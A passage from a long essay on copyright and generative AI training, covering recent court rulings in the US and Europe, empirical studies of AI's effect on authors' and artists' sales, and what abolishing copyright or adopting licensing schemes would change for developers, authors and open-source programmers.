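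Advocates on each side read the decision differently. The Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners, published Kevin Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). The court's reasoning on licensing markets gives him grounds for that view, because book publishers can point to far more training deals than Thomson Reuters could. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work widely read, calls the decision a disservice to fair use and says the judges misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be put in only a few ways. If a headnote says little more than the opinion it summarises, there may be nothing in it that belongs to Thomson Reuters, and so no protected market to harm.

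The ruling did not end the lawsuit. It decided an interlocutory appeal, taken before the trial court had finished, and dealt only with whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use of them was fair. Ross has long been out of business.

### No injury, no lawsuit

Two American news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI in 2024 under a statute that forbids removing copyright information from a work. They alleged that OpenAI had removed authors' names, titles and copyright notices from their articles before training on them. The case did not reach the question of fair use.

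In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed the case because the publishers had not shown a concrete injury, which the US Constitution requires of anyone who sues in a federal court. They had not identified any answer in which ChatGPT repeated one of their articles, and she thought the chance of this happening was remote. She wrote that their real objection was to OpenAI using their articles without paying. In April 2025 she refused to let them amend the complaint.

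An abolitionist would say that a consistent legal system would treat every training copy that nobody reads this way. But McMahon's reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary infringement claims. Courts have long treated unauthorised copying as an injury in itself, much like a trespass, and she found no comparable tradition for removing a name from a copy that stays private. Another judge in the same court let a similar claim by *The Intercept* proceed. The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* have made a similar complaint about notices missing from code.

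### Europe asks whether there is a copy

European countries have no fair use doctrine with a fourth factor. A copy is unlawful unless a specific exception covers it, so disputes are mostly about what counts as a copy and which exceptions apply. Since 2019 EU law has had an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data. It lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for this purpose, unless the owner has reserved the right. Owners don't have to show financial harm to reserve it.

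In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court applied these rules to ChatGPT. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Simple requests made the chatbot print large parts of them. The court inferred that the model weights contained the lyrics, and held that fixing them there was itself a reproduction, even though the weights are only numbers and nobody can locate a particular song in them. The mining exception did not apply, the court reasoned, because it covers copies made to analyse a text, whereas a model that has memorised a song keeps the song. The court also held OpenAI, not the user who typed the request, responsible for the lyrics in the output. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

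A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about model weights. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" which Stability had brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that the weights were not one because they neither stored nor reproduced Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over generated images that bore versions of its watermark. In December 2025, it obtained permission to appeal the ruling on the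 weights.

The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the facts differed. The model in the Munich case could reproduce lyrics, while nobody in the London case claimed that the model stored a copy of any picture. The US Copyright Office's test, based on whether a model has memorised a substantial part of a work, would allow both results.

An abolitionist would object in principle to the European approach because it gives even less weight than fair use does to whether anyone was harmed. GEMA did not have to prove that anyone who read "Männer" in a chatbot would otherwise have paid for it. In practice, though, the approach can be easier on AI companies. Once Smith had found no copy in the weights, Getty's lost licence fees were irrelevant to that claim, whereas an American judge might have counted them.

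The Court of Justice of the European Union received its first case about generative AI in 2025. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, had sued Google because Google's chatbot summarized an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A court near Budapest referred the case, and none of its questions concerned how many readers the publisher had lost. It asked whether training a model on a press article is a reproduction and, if so, whether the exception for text and data mining covers it. It also asked whether a chatbot communicates an article to the public when its answer contains part of the text, given that it only predicts likely words, and whether Google is responsible for an answer that a user's request prompted.

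## Studies of what generative AI does to authors' markets

The judges in the American cases had little evidence of what AI had done to authors' sales. Researchers have since measured some of the effects, but a fall in sales doesn't show that copying caused it. A thriller writer may lose readers because a company trained its model on her books, or because AI now lets anyone produce a thriller for a few dollars.

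The licensed-data test separates these causes by whether her loss would remain if the developers had trained their model only on licensed and public-domain works. Tech Policy Press' *AI training the licensing mirage and effective alternatives to support creative workers* argues that many artists' losses would remain. A company that can save money by generating its illustrations will do so whether or not the developer paid for the training data, and the illustrator may be out of work.

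If generative AI does not reduce authors' sales, training on their works has not harmed them through lost sales. If it does, but a model trained only on licensed works would reduce sales just as much, authors are still worse off, and abolitionists can claim only that the copying did not cause the harm.

Many cases probably fall in between. In the earlier example of A and the AI thrillers, copying caused most of her lost sales but not all of them. The example's numbers were invented. None of the studies below compares an ordinary model with one trained only on licensed works, so their evidence on the test is indirect.

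### Imitating a particular author

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, tested how well AI can stand in for a particular writer. They asked three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 28 writers from leading American postgraduate programmes in creative writing to produce passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. All received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the new passage's content. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

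The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training on a small, specialised set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. For each author, they trained a separate version of the model to turn these descriptions back into that author's prose. The training data excluded the passages that the human writers were imitating.

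| Share of comparisons that the AI passage won | Ordinary models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert readers, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

The paper reports its main results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. Its odds ratio of 8.16 for the experts' judgments of style means that the fine-tuned AI won about three in four comparisons. The percentages for the ordinary models come from the same conversion.

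Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 buys only raw text, which somebody would still have to shape into a novel. Readers chose between short passages without having to pay for them, and the general readers seldom agreed with one another about quality.

The experiment is the best evidence that training on a particular author's books matters. Fine-tuned models had a higher share of wins than ordinary models, by a median of 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality. The gain in style must have come mostly from the author's own books, but the gain in quality may not have. The researchers didn't test this by fine-tuning a model on other good prose, such as novels out of copyright. Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing the clichés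 that expert readers disliked, and training on many other books might have done that just as well.

A writer with a distinctive style does better under the licensed-data test than most authors, because a model not trained on her books would probably imitate her less well. Judge Chhabria had guessed that famous writers were the least exposed to AI competition. Chakrabarty and colleagues think their results suggest the opposite, since a famous author's value lies in a voice that a model can learn cheaply. They conclude that fine-tuning a model on one author's works to emulate her should not be fair use, but that general-purpose models have a stronger claim to the defence.

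An abolitionist can point out that the human writers were also imitating these authors, and that copyright doesn't protect style. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that a thousand people who wrote romance novels after reading Barbara Cartland would compete with her without infringing. They answer that "humans read; AI systems copy". This explains why the law treats the two differently, but losing the same readers to human imitators would hurt Cartland just as much. Chhabria's point about scale is a stronger reply, because skilled imitators used to cost $25,000 a book.

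### What people ask chatbots for

An author can also lose a sale when a reader gets what he wants from a chatbot. At a conference of intellectual property scholars in August 2026, Stefan Bechtold presented work with David Abrams and Christian Peukert on how often this might happen. They use WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. According to the conference notes *IPSC Closing Plenary Session*, they have so far focused on a random sample of 10,000 English prompts.

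An AI model classified each exchange and flagged 3.7 per cent as carrying some risk of copyright infringement, as when a user asked for a *Simpsons* episode in which Homer becomes addicted to drugs. Between 1.19 per cent and a little over 2 per cent could have substituted for a work, for example by replacing a chemistry textbook. The two groups overlapped very little.

These figures give some support to the no-harm claim. At most a few hundred of the 10,000 exchanges could have replaced a work, and some of those users would never have bought one. The small overlap supports the narrower claim, because most answers that might replace a textbook don't seem to reproduce protected text.

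But most of the conversations were with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much weaker than current models. Counting prompts also misses most of the harm that dilution theorists worry about. If someone uses a chatbot to write a thriller and sells 1,000 copies, those sales don't appear in the data. The share of use that matters also depends on the kind of author. The *New York Times* says that between 14 and 24 per cent of ChatGPT use is searching for information, which matters more to a newspaper than to a novelist.

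### Two studies of books on Amazon

Self-published e-books are a good place to look for dilution because anyone can list one on Amazon at almost no cost. Joel Waldfogel, who had found no decline in the quality of music after Napster, studied them with Imke Reimers in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026). They report that new e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month before ChatGPT to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Detection software found AI text in over half of the 2025 releases they sampled.

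The AI books attracted fewer readers, receiving about 61 per cent fewer ratings than human-written books in the same category and month. Most of the gap arose because weaker authors were more likely to use AI. The number of human-written books and their readership stayed roughly constant, and authors who had published before ChatGPT released more books after 2023. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the AI books made readers about 7 per cent better off in 2025. A later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain only as modest and adds that the established authors' output of books without AI text held steady.

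This is the strongest field evidence for the no-harm claim, but it covers how much authors write and how many ratings they get, not how much they earn. An author can publish as many books as before and earn less from each.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied earnings in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, using a large publisher's daily sales and prices for 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran detection software on the full text of each. Books that were more than a quarter AI text made up 20 per cent of the titles and 12 per cent of early sales, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026.

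They then compared what books earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. Among books with no detected AI text, 2025 releases earned less on average than 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. In the eighth, which combined fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, average revenue rose by 35 per cent. AI had arrived latest and spread least in that genre.

The paper's headline figures are less reliable. It reports that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. The sample contains no books from before 2023, so it starts with one quarter's releases and adds each later quarter's. Most novels sell best when they are new, so revenue per book would have fallen in this sample even without AI. The paper's comparison of books' first 90 days avoids this problem.

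Even that comparison is only suggestive, because genres differ in many ways. Average revenue per book also rose in 2024, when AI books were already common, before falling in 2025. But the fall among human-written books can't be caused by averaging in thousands of AI titles that hardly sell. Together, the two studies fit a market in which human authors kept writing and, at least in genre fiction, came to earn less per book.

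The sales study also measured how much of each book consists of rare phrases, meaning those found in at most five older books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. The 50 best-selling AI books averaged 45 per cent, against 38 per cent for the 50 best-selling books without AI text. Among the AI bestsellers, those with a higher share of rare phrases earned more. This may mean that AI books succeed partly by recombining other writers' distinctive language. However, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues say the measure can't show copying from any particular title, and the bestsellers without AI text scored nearly as high.

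They also concede in a footnote that copyright gives an author no claim over competition from works that copied nothing. Their evidence therefore shows a loss, but not how much of it would remain under the licensed-data test. In a genre that repeats familiar plots, such as romance, a model trained on a few thousand licensed books might write novels that sell nearly as well.

### Pictures and freelance work

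The best-designed field study concerns stock images, the ready-made pictures that companies license for websites and advertisements. In December 2022 a large marketplace began accepting labelled AI images in some categories but kept banning them in others over legal concerns about brand names. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared the two sets of categories before and after the change, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole marketplace.

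After AI images became available, the number of active artists who didn't use AI fell by about 23 per cent. Sales of their images also fell substantially, although total sales rose by 39 per cent. Every image had the same price, so buyers did not switch to save money. They had more images to choose from, and the average quality of new ones had risen slightly. Some niche categories shifted almost entirely to AI images.

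This counts against any general claim that generative AI does artists no harm. Whether the artists had a right to keep those customers is a separate question, as it was for the shopkeeper with a new rival. The study also doesn't show whether copying harmed them, because the marketplace's rule determined which images people could sell there, not how developers had trained their models.

A study of Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art, also points to competition. An AI tool called NovelAI began generating pictures in this style in October 2022. At first it was much better at single illustrations than at comics, which need characters to look the same from panel to panel. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) therefore uses comic artists as the comparison group. Relative to them, illustrators who didn't use AI posted 10.1 per cent fewer works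 after the launch, and those of them who linked to places where fans could pay them posted 14.3 per cent fewer. Illustrators cut back most if they drew characters from franchises for which AI users had posted large numbers of pictures, such as *Pokémon*.

Kim and colleagues cite one result that concerns the copying itself. Peukert and others found in 2024 that photographers uploaded fewer pictures when developers used their work to train AI. The missing photographs are also a loss to the public. A licence might have prevented this loss if the photographers objected to the lack of permission or payment, but not if they feared being replaced.

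Freelancers have lost work too. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for easily automated writing and coding jobs on a leading freelance platform fell by 21 per cent relative to postings for more manual work. Postings for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that requests for content writing on Upwork declined sharply and that people often use ChatGPT for the same task.

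*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that freelancers whose work depends on language are more exposed to losses, while some technical workers gain. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* finds little evidence that American artists' earnings had fallen by 2023, though generative AI was still new then.

The narrower claim looks strongest for this kind of work. A client who needs 200 words about a garden hose wants competent prose in no particular writer's style, and a model trained on licensed text could very probably supply it. An established novelist, by contrast, can at least argue that a model would have to be trained on her books to replace her.

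### When paying creators costs them sales

Creators might lose customers to AI even if AI companies paid them for training data. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) built an economic model in which payment makes creators lose more customers.

In the model, a platform sells pictures by two creators, one better than the other, and pictures from an AI trained on the work of both. It sets one price for human-made pictures and another for AI pictures. Each creator receives a share of the revenue from her own sales and has to cover the cost of staying on the platform. A creator who leaves takes her work out of the training data.

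Suppose first that the platform pays nothing for training. The weaker creator stays only if her sales cover her costs. If she left, the AI would get worse, so the platform keeps human-made pictures cheap enough that some customers still buy hers.

If the platform has to share its AI revenue with the creators, the weaker creator can cover her costs even when nobody buys her pictures. The platform no longer needs to protect her sales, so it raises the price of human-made pictures, and customers move to the AI.

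The table shows the formulas' results for every 1,000 customers, using the paper's example values, in which creators receive 30 per cent of revenue. One unit of price equals $10.

| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human-made picture | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Customers of the better creator | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 49 | 0 |
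| Customers of the AI | 602 | 925 |
| Better creator's income before costs | $367 | $904 |
| Weaker creator's income before costs | $52 | $763 |

The AI's quality and cost are the same in both columns, so the platform's pricing alone causes the extra displacement. Both creators end up richer, even though one has no customers left. Customers are worse off, because those who still want a human-made picture pay more for it, and those who switch pay the most they would be willing to pay for the AI's. As the AI improves, it eventually takes the whole market, and both creators earn only training income.

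These results support the narrower claim about lost sales, since the creators lose more sales when they consent and are paid. They also distinguish losing customers from being harmed, which most of the field studies can't do. In this model an unpaid creator is far poorer than one who gets a share, but whether missing out on that share counts as a loss depends on the baseline for comparison, as with any unpaid licence fee.

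The result depends on the AI earning nothing without the creators' work and on customers being able to get exactly what they want from it without much effort. If prompting is difficult enough, the weaker creator regains some customers. The main version also assumes that the creators split the training income equally. If the platform instead paid according to how much each creator's work improved the AI, a creator who added little might not earn enough to stay.

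The platform in the model also needs creators to stay, which makes it more like a stock-image marketplace than a company such as Anthropic. A novelist who gives up writing doesn't remove her books from an AI model already trained on them, so the company has much less reason to keep her in business, whether or not it pays her.

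## What abolishing copyright would change for AI training

If Congress repealed copyright, courts would no longer have to decide whether AI training is fair use, because copying would no longer be infringement. But AI companies would lose their own copyrights too, and authors would keep whatever protection other laws give them. The example of a start-up that builds a chatbot after repeal, in the same way that Anthropic built Claude, helps show who would gain.

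### From pirate library to chatbot

The start-up begins by collecting books. Judge Alsup ruled against Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies, but after repeal the start-up could download the same seven million files without legal risk. It would need to buy print books only for titles that nobody had scanned. Anyone could openly and legally run what is now a pirate library.

Two related US rules would also lose their force. The ban on breaking digital locks covers only copyrighted works, and the ban on removing authors' names and copyright notices applies only if removal helps someone infringe copyright or hides infringement. The legal scholar David Atkinson reports in *Unfair Learning* (2025) that copyright claims and claims under the statute containing these bans are by far the most common against generative AI developers.

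The start-up could then keep every book for ever, sell the collection to other developers and make as many training copies as it needed. Abolition would remove a large financial risk. The *New York Times* alleges that OpenAI infringed ten million works, and Atkinson calculates that damages at the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work would come to $1.5 trillion. In *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* (2026), however, he puts the likely award at a few billion dollars at most.

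The finished chatbot might recite whole chapters of Andrea Bartz's *The Lost Night*. Anthropic uses filters to prevent this, but the start-up could leave them out. Few people would read the book this way, because they could download all of it for free elsewhere.

Abolishing copyright would make chatbots a greater threat to newspapers. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Copyright & AI*, thinks a chatbot that can fetch and summarise today's paper can replace a subscription. Publishers already have limited protection against such summaries, because they mostly take facts, which copyright doesn't cover. After repeal, the chatbot could reproduce entire articles.

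### What developers would lose

Copyright covers the code the start-up writes to train its model and the app its customers use. After repeal, a rival who got hold of that code could run or sell it. The start-up might not lose any protection for its model weights. US copyright requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights, so copyright may never have covered them.

Chatbot answers are in a similar position. Techdirt's *AI Is Making Many People Rethink Copyright* quotes the US Copyright Office's view that prompts alone are unlikely to make the output copyrightable. A person who rewrites and arranges generated text can hold copyright in those contributions today, but would lose it if copyright were abolished.

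According to Music Business Worldwide's *'All-out war'*, OpenAI was investigating whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used its intellectual property without permission, while telling American courts that its own training on other people's work was fair use. If copyright were abolished, it would not stop DeepSeek from training on ChatGPT's answers or OpenAI from training on novels.

### Secrecy and contracts

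Most of the remaining protection would depend on secrecy or contracts. A company that guards its weights carefully can treat them as a trade secret and sue an employee who sells them, or a rival who knowingly buys them from a thief, but this protection ends once the secret becomes generally known. A newspaper could put its articles behind a paywall and make subscribers agree not to copy them. Privacy law would still limit what developers do with personal information, and fraud law would apply to anyone who sold generated thrillers as Bartz's own.

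This does little for a novelist, who has to show strangers her whole text to sell it. Some libertarians have hoped that contracts could replace copyright. The economist Murray Rothbard imagined that Brown invents a mousetrap and shows it to Green on condition that Green keeps it secret. Green makes copies anyway. Black, who has promised nothing, sees one and builds his own. Rothbard argued that Green never had the right to copy the trap, so Black can't have acquired that right from him.

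Kinsella replies on C4SIF (2025) that Black doesn't need to acquire anything from Green. A contract binds only the people who made it, whereas property rights bind everyone. Rothbard can apply the restriction to Black only by assuming that somebody already owns the design, which is the point in dispute.

Kinsella also thinks such contracts would fail commercially. Suppose Amazon made everyone who bought a $20 novel promise not to copy it. If the penalty was one dollar, many buyers would pay it and copy the book. If the penalty was millions of dollars, most people would refuse the risk and find a free copy instead. Even if some people agreed to the contract, one of them could break the promise and post the text, and then anyone else could print and sell it.

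He is right about contracts, and the same limit applies to AI companies. If a start-up logs in to a newspaper's site and accepts its terms, those terms bind it, but they don't bind a start-up that finds the same articles on somebody else's site. Likewise, if OpenAI's customers post a million ChatGPT answers online, a competitor that collects them breaks no contract.

Contracts work better when the buyers are few and easy to trace. A newspaper could sell its private archive to ten AI companies on strict terms and sue for a large sum if one leaked it. It couldn't police 100,000 readers that way. After repeal, AI companies would therefore pay mostly the owners of unpublished material for training data, and novelists would receive very little.

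Abolishing copyright might even make terms of service stronger in the United States. Atkinson notes that the Copyright Act often preempts, or overrides, other claims against copiers, such as breach of contract and unjust enrichment. If Congress repealed the whole Act, publishers could bring claims that are preempted today, and states might pass their own copyright laws. To prevent this, Congress would have to remove the exclusive rights but keep the preemption rule.

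### Whether large companies would gain

Gwern thinks abolishing copyright would probably be good on balance but terrible for software. Companies would stop giving customers programs they could copy and run everything on their own servers or on locked devices such as iPhones. They would also take whatever other people published openly, including code that copyleft licences now protect, without giving anything back.

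The strongest AI models already run on their owners' servers, so repealing copyright would change less for those owners than for developers who let people download their weights under a licence. Without copyright, the licence conditions would bind only people who had agreed to them, and developers who cared about the conditions might stop releasing weights.

Publishers might also become more secretive. According to an EFF post reproduced on C4SIF, newspapers had begun by March 2026 to block the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves old web pages. They would have more reason to do this without copyright.

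On the other hand, a start-up would pay no more than Google for published text. If a training licence cost $100 a book, licensing 480,000 books, roughly the number in Anthropic's settlement, would cost $48 million. A large company could afford that, but most university laboratories could not. After repeal, neither would have to pay for permission.

Copyhype, a blog that defends copyright, argues that collecting and cleaning data at the scale of AI training is expensive even without copyright, so big companies would still have the advantage. Its example is Anthropic, which hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to build a collection that other companies wouldn't have. Companies such as Google, Meta and X also hold huge amounts of unpublished data, and repealing copyright wouldn't give others access to it.

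Repeal would probably help small developers get books and web pages, but large companies would keep their advantage from private data, and that advantage might grow. Atkinson and the EFF disagree about nearly everything else in this debate, but both want antitrust law, not copyright, to deal with concentration among AI companies.

### "Delete all IP law"

On 11 April 2025 Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, posted "delete all IP law" on X, and X's owner, Elon Musk, replied "I agree". Advanced Television's *Dorsey, Musk* (2025) reported that Ed Newton-Rex, whose non-profit certifies AI companies that respect creators' rights, called this "all-out war on creators". Nicole Shanahan, a lawyer and patent specialist who ran for vice-president in 2024, objected that only intellectual property law separates human creations from AI creations. Dorsey answered that creativity separates them, and that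 the current system leaves payment to gatekeepers who don't pay fairly.

*Jack Dorsey and Elon Musk Call for Abolition of "All IP Law"* (2025), a patent law blog post, raises the question of which laws Dorsey meant. If he included trade secret law, an AI company couldn't use it against a rival that bought its stolen weights. The post suggests that the two men cared less about principle than about lawsuits over AI training. It argues that companies with enough money can often manage without legal rights, while individuals and small firms need them as leverage.

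Tiffany Li, a law professor, called deleting all IP law "a bit ridiculous" in ABA Journal's *Why Musk and Dorsey want to 'delete all IP law'*, because intellectual property has its roots in the US Constitution. But the Constitution allows Congress to grant copyrights without requiring it to, so an ordinary statute could repeal them. Her better objection is the practical one that other countries might respond by refusing to enforce American companies' rights, including those of AI companies that sell software abroad.

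Musk's own companies would lose the copyright in their software under full repeal. The largest AI developers have asked for something much narrower. OpenAI praised America's "robust, balanced intellectual property system" in its 2025 proposals to the US government, which Techdirt quotes, and asked only that models stay free to learn from copyrighted material. Google defended fair use and exceptions for text and data mining.

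An exemption for AI training would let a developer copy every novel for training, as repeal would, but the developer could still sue anyone who copied its code. Bartz could still sue a stranger for posting her novel online, but not a company for training on it.

### Whether people deserve the same exemption

Atkinson thinks nobody can justify treating companies better than people in this way. He takes the arguments for excusing AI training and applies them to humans. Consider a student who downloads 1,000 pirated novels to learn how to write:

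- Developers say they transform what they copy, because novels go in and something different comes out. The student's stories will also differ from what she read.
- Developers say they need whole books to improve their models. She needs whole books to improve her writing.
- Developers say their models seldom repeat the training text. She remembers much less of it than a model does.
- Developers say that what their models write rarely competes with the originals. She can write far fewer books than a model.

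If these arguments excuse the developer, they also excuse the student, and then hardly anyone would have to pay for a novel. Atkinson sees three options: exempt both people and AI companies, exempt only people, or exempt neither. He prefers the last. Kinsella would gladly accept the first, so the argument doesn't count against abolishing copyright, but it does count against keeping copyright and exempting only AI developers.

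One reply is that a model doesn't enjoy a novel. Atkinson quotes the law professor Oren Bracha, who argues that copyright has nothing to do with copies that nobody uses as expression. Atkinson answers that readers don't always want enjoyment either, and that a student who wants only the facts in a textbook still has to pay for it. He adds that it would be strange for a model to have more rights than a person because it is less like a human.

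A better reply is to compare lost sales. If twenty AI developers each take a $10 novel without paying, its author and publisher lose at most $200. If 100,000 readers take it and half of them would have bought a copy, the loss is $500,000. An excuse that does little damage when a few companies use it could ruin the market if everyone could use it. Atkinson could point out that the companies do their damage later, when generated books compete with hers. But that harm is market dilution, which the student's reading doesn't cause, so the two cases are no longer alike.

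The blogger giovanh suggests a rule outside Atkinson's three options. People may learn anything they like from a book they can lawfully access, but they may not pirate a book to learn from it. Likewise, a company could train on books it had bought and on public web pages, but not on a pirate library. Alsup's ruling comes close to this. The rule would treat the student and the company alike, and both would have to pay for the first copy.

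Atkinson objects to the part about web pages. Pirated books turn up on public websites, and he thinks that if companies could train on anything public, people would start moving paywalled material there for the companies to use. A court could deal with obvious cases, since a company that finds a new bestseller on a stranger's website can guess that it's pirated. Articles and photographs would be harder to judge because so many sites repost them.

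Atkinson also argues that if the law must favour someone, it should favour people, since only people have produced new scientific theories and unprecedented mathematical proofs. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* reads the Constitution differently, arguing that technological progress is as important as creative progress. Atkinson's point about proofs is already out of date, because in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in computer science. But his main argument depends only on the claim that the student's case is as good as the company's.

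### Four policies

Kinsella has written on C4SIF that copyright is incompatible with AI, and that the licence fees AI companies pay to publishers are a "ransom". He expects copyright to survive because people respond to each bad result by asking for a better balance, but he hopes AI will help people avoid copyright. One of his examples is a pair of Czech ice dancers at the 2026 Winter Olympics who, frustrated by copyright problems with songs, danced to an AI-generated track in the style of the 1990s.

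He calls the EFF hypocritical for complaining about copyright's effects without opposing copyright. The EFF wants to keep copyright and rely on fair use. It rejects the market dilution argument because copyright "punishes infringement, not competition" (EFF, 2026). It also says a duty to license would limit AI development to companies that have large collections or can afford to buy access. Ross Intelligence, for instance, asked Westlaw for a licence before their lawsuit, and Westlaw refused.

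The EFF doubts that creators would see much of the money. Spotify gave the major record labels a combined 18 per cent stake, but artists rarely benefited. The EFF would use labour, privacy and antitrust laws to deal with job losses and market power. That seems a weak answer for novelists and freelance illustrators, who are seldom employees and often fall outside labour law.

*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposes a "learnright", a new right to license AI training. It would be added to the six exclusive rights that US copyright owners already have. Copyright has always let people learn from a work without permission, but *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'* (Malone and Pasquale, 2026) argues that this rule assumed the limits of human learning. With a learnright, an author could charge for training even if courts decided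 that training copies were fair use.

Under their scheme, copyright owners would have to opt in. They could negotiate through a clearing house like ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, or through a broker of their choice. Large companies would pay more than start-ups. Auditors would check what each company had trained on, employees who reported unlicensed use would get rewards, and penalties would exceed the unpaid fees.

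RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* points out that the learnright proposal includes no statutory text, so it's unclear what would count as learning, and that a single body licensing a whole industry's work could break antitrust law. Payments might also be small. If AI companies paid $1 billion a year and ten million owners shared it equally, each would get $100 a year.

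Rightsholders' organisations say that training already requires permission. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, wants legislation to confirm this and a collective licensing system to make it practical. Penguin Random House prints a notice in its books forbidding anyone to train AI on them. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, makes the case on behalf of the Copyright Alliance. These groups want developers to be required to get a licence. Under a compulsory licence, by contrast, the owner can't refuse and usually has to accept a price set by the government. If training always needed permission, Bartz could refuse any offer, and Westlaw could refuse Ross a licence again.

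| Policy | May a developer train on a published novel without permission? | Does the author get paid for training? | Does the developer keep copyright in its code? | May readers share the novel freely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinsella's abolition | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The EFF's fair-use defence | Usually | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Learnright | Not if the owner has opted in | Yes, if she opts in and grants a licence | Yes | No |
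| Rightsholders' mandatory licensing | No | Yes, if she grants a licence | Yes | No |

The two licensing policies pay people for supplying training data, not for losing work to AI. A copywriter whose work no developer copied could lose all her clients to a chatbot and receive nothing under either policy.

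## Open-source licences and AI rewrites of code

Open-source programmers mostly give their software away, so lost sales matter little to them. Many still rely on copyright to stop others from making shared code proprietary. Abolitionists find this objection to ending copyright awkward, since much of it comes from programmers who also dislike copyright.

### Why copyleft needs copyright

Suppose a programmer, Ines, writes a program that catalogues bird sightings and releases it under the GPL. A company that sells an improved version has to offer its customers the source code, the readable text that programmers edit, under the same licence. This duty applies only when the company distributes copies, so a company that improves the program for its own staff, or runs it on its own servers for customers to use through a website, has no such duty under the ordinary GPL.

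The company never signed a contract with Ines. The 1991 version of the GPL says, "You are not required to accept this License, since you have not signed it," but adds that nothing else gives the reader permission to change or distribute the program. A company that ignores the conditions is therefore distributing Ines's work without permission, which infringes her copyright just as selling a pirated novel would infringe Andrea Bartz's. If Congress repealed copyright, the company wouldn't need her permission and could ignore her conditions. The Free Software Foundation Europe's guide *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) states the general rule that nobody can attach licence terms, including copyleft terms, to a program that has no copyright.

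Contract law would be a poor substitute for copyright, even against a company that had agreed to the terms, because damages for breach of contract usually depend on how much money the other side lost. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. A competitor copied some of its files into a commercial product and left out the credits that the project's open-source licence required. The trial judge saw this as a possible breach of contract and refused to order the competitor to stop. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the licence's terms were conditions on the permission to copy, so copying outside them could infringe copyright. Jacobsen charged nothing for the software, but the appeals judges pointed out that people who give software away can still gain from it, for instance through reputation and the improvements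 that strangers send back.

### Stallman's objection and the abolitionists' reply

Richard Stallman, who wrote the GPL, based his objection to the Swedish Pirate Party's five-year copyright on the GPL's dependence on copyright. Suppose Ines and a software company both publish programs in 2030, and both copyrights run out in 2035. The company can then copy Ines's source code into its closed products. She gets very little in return, because the company sold only the compiled program, which consists of machine instructions that people find very hard to read or change. The company never has to publish its source code, and Stallman presumed that most companies wouldn't. The company can also make customers agree not to share the program, or design it to stop working after five years.

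Some developers asked the party to give free programs a longer copyright. Stallman thought ten years would be enough, but the party's leaders didn't want a special case. He proposed instead that companies would have to place a program's source code in escrow with a third party when they released the program, and that the source would enter the public domain after five years. He could accept losing copyleft on those terms because he regards it only as a means to users' freedom.

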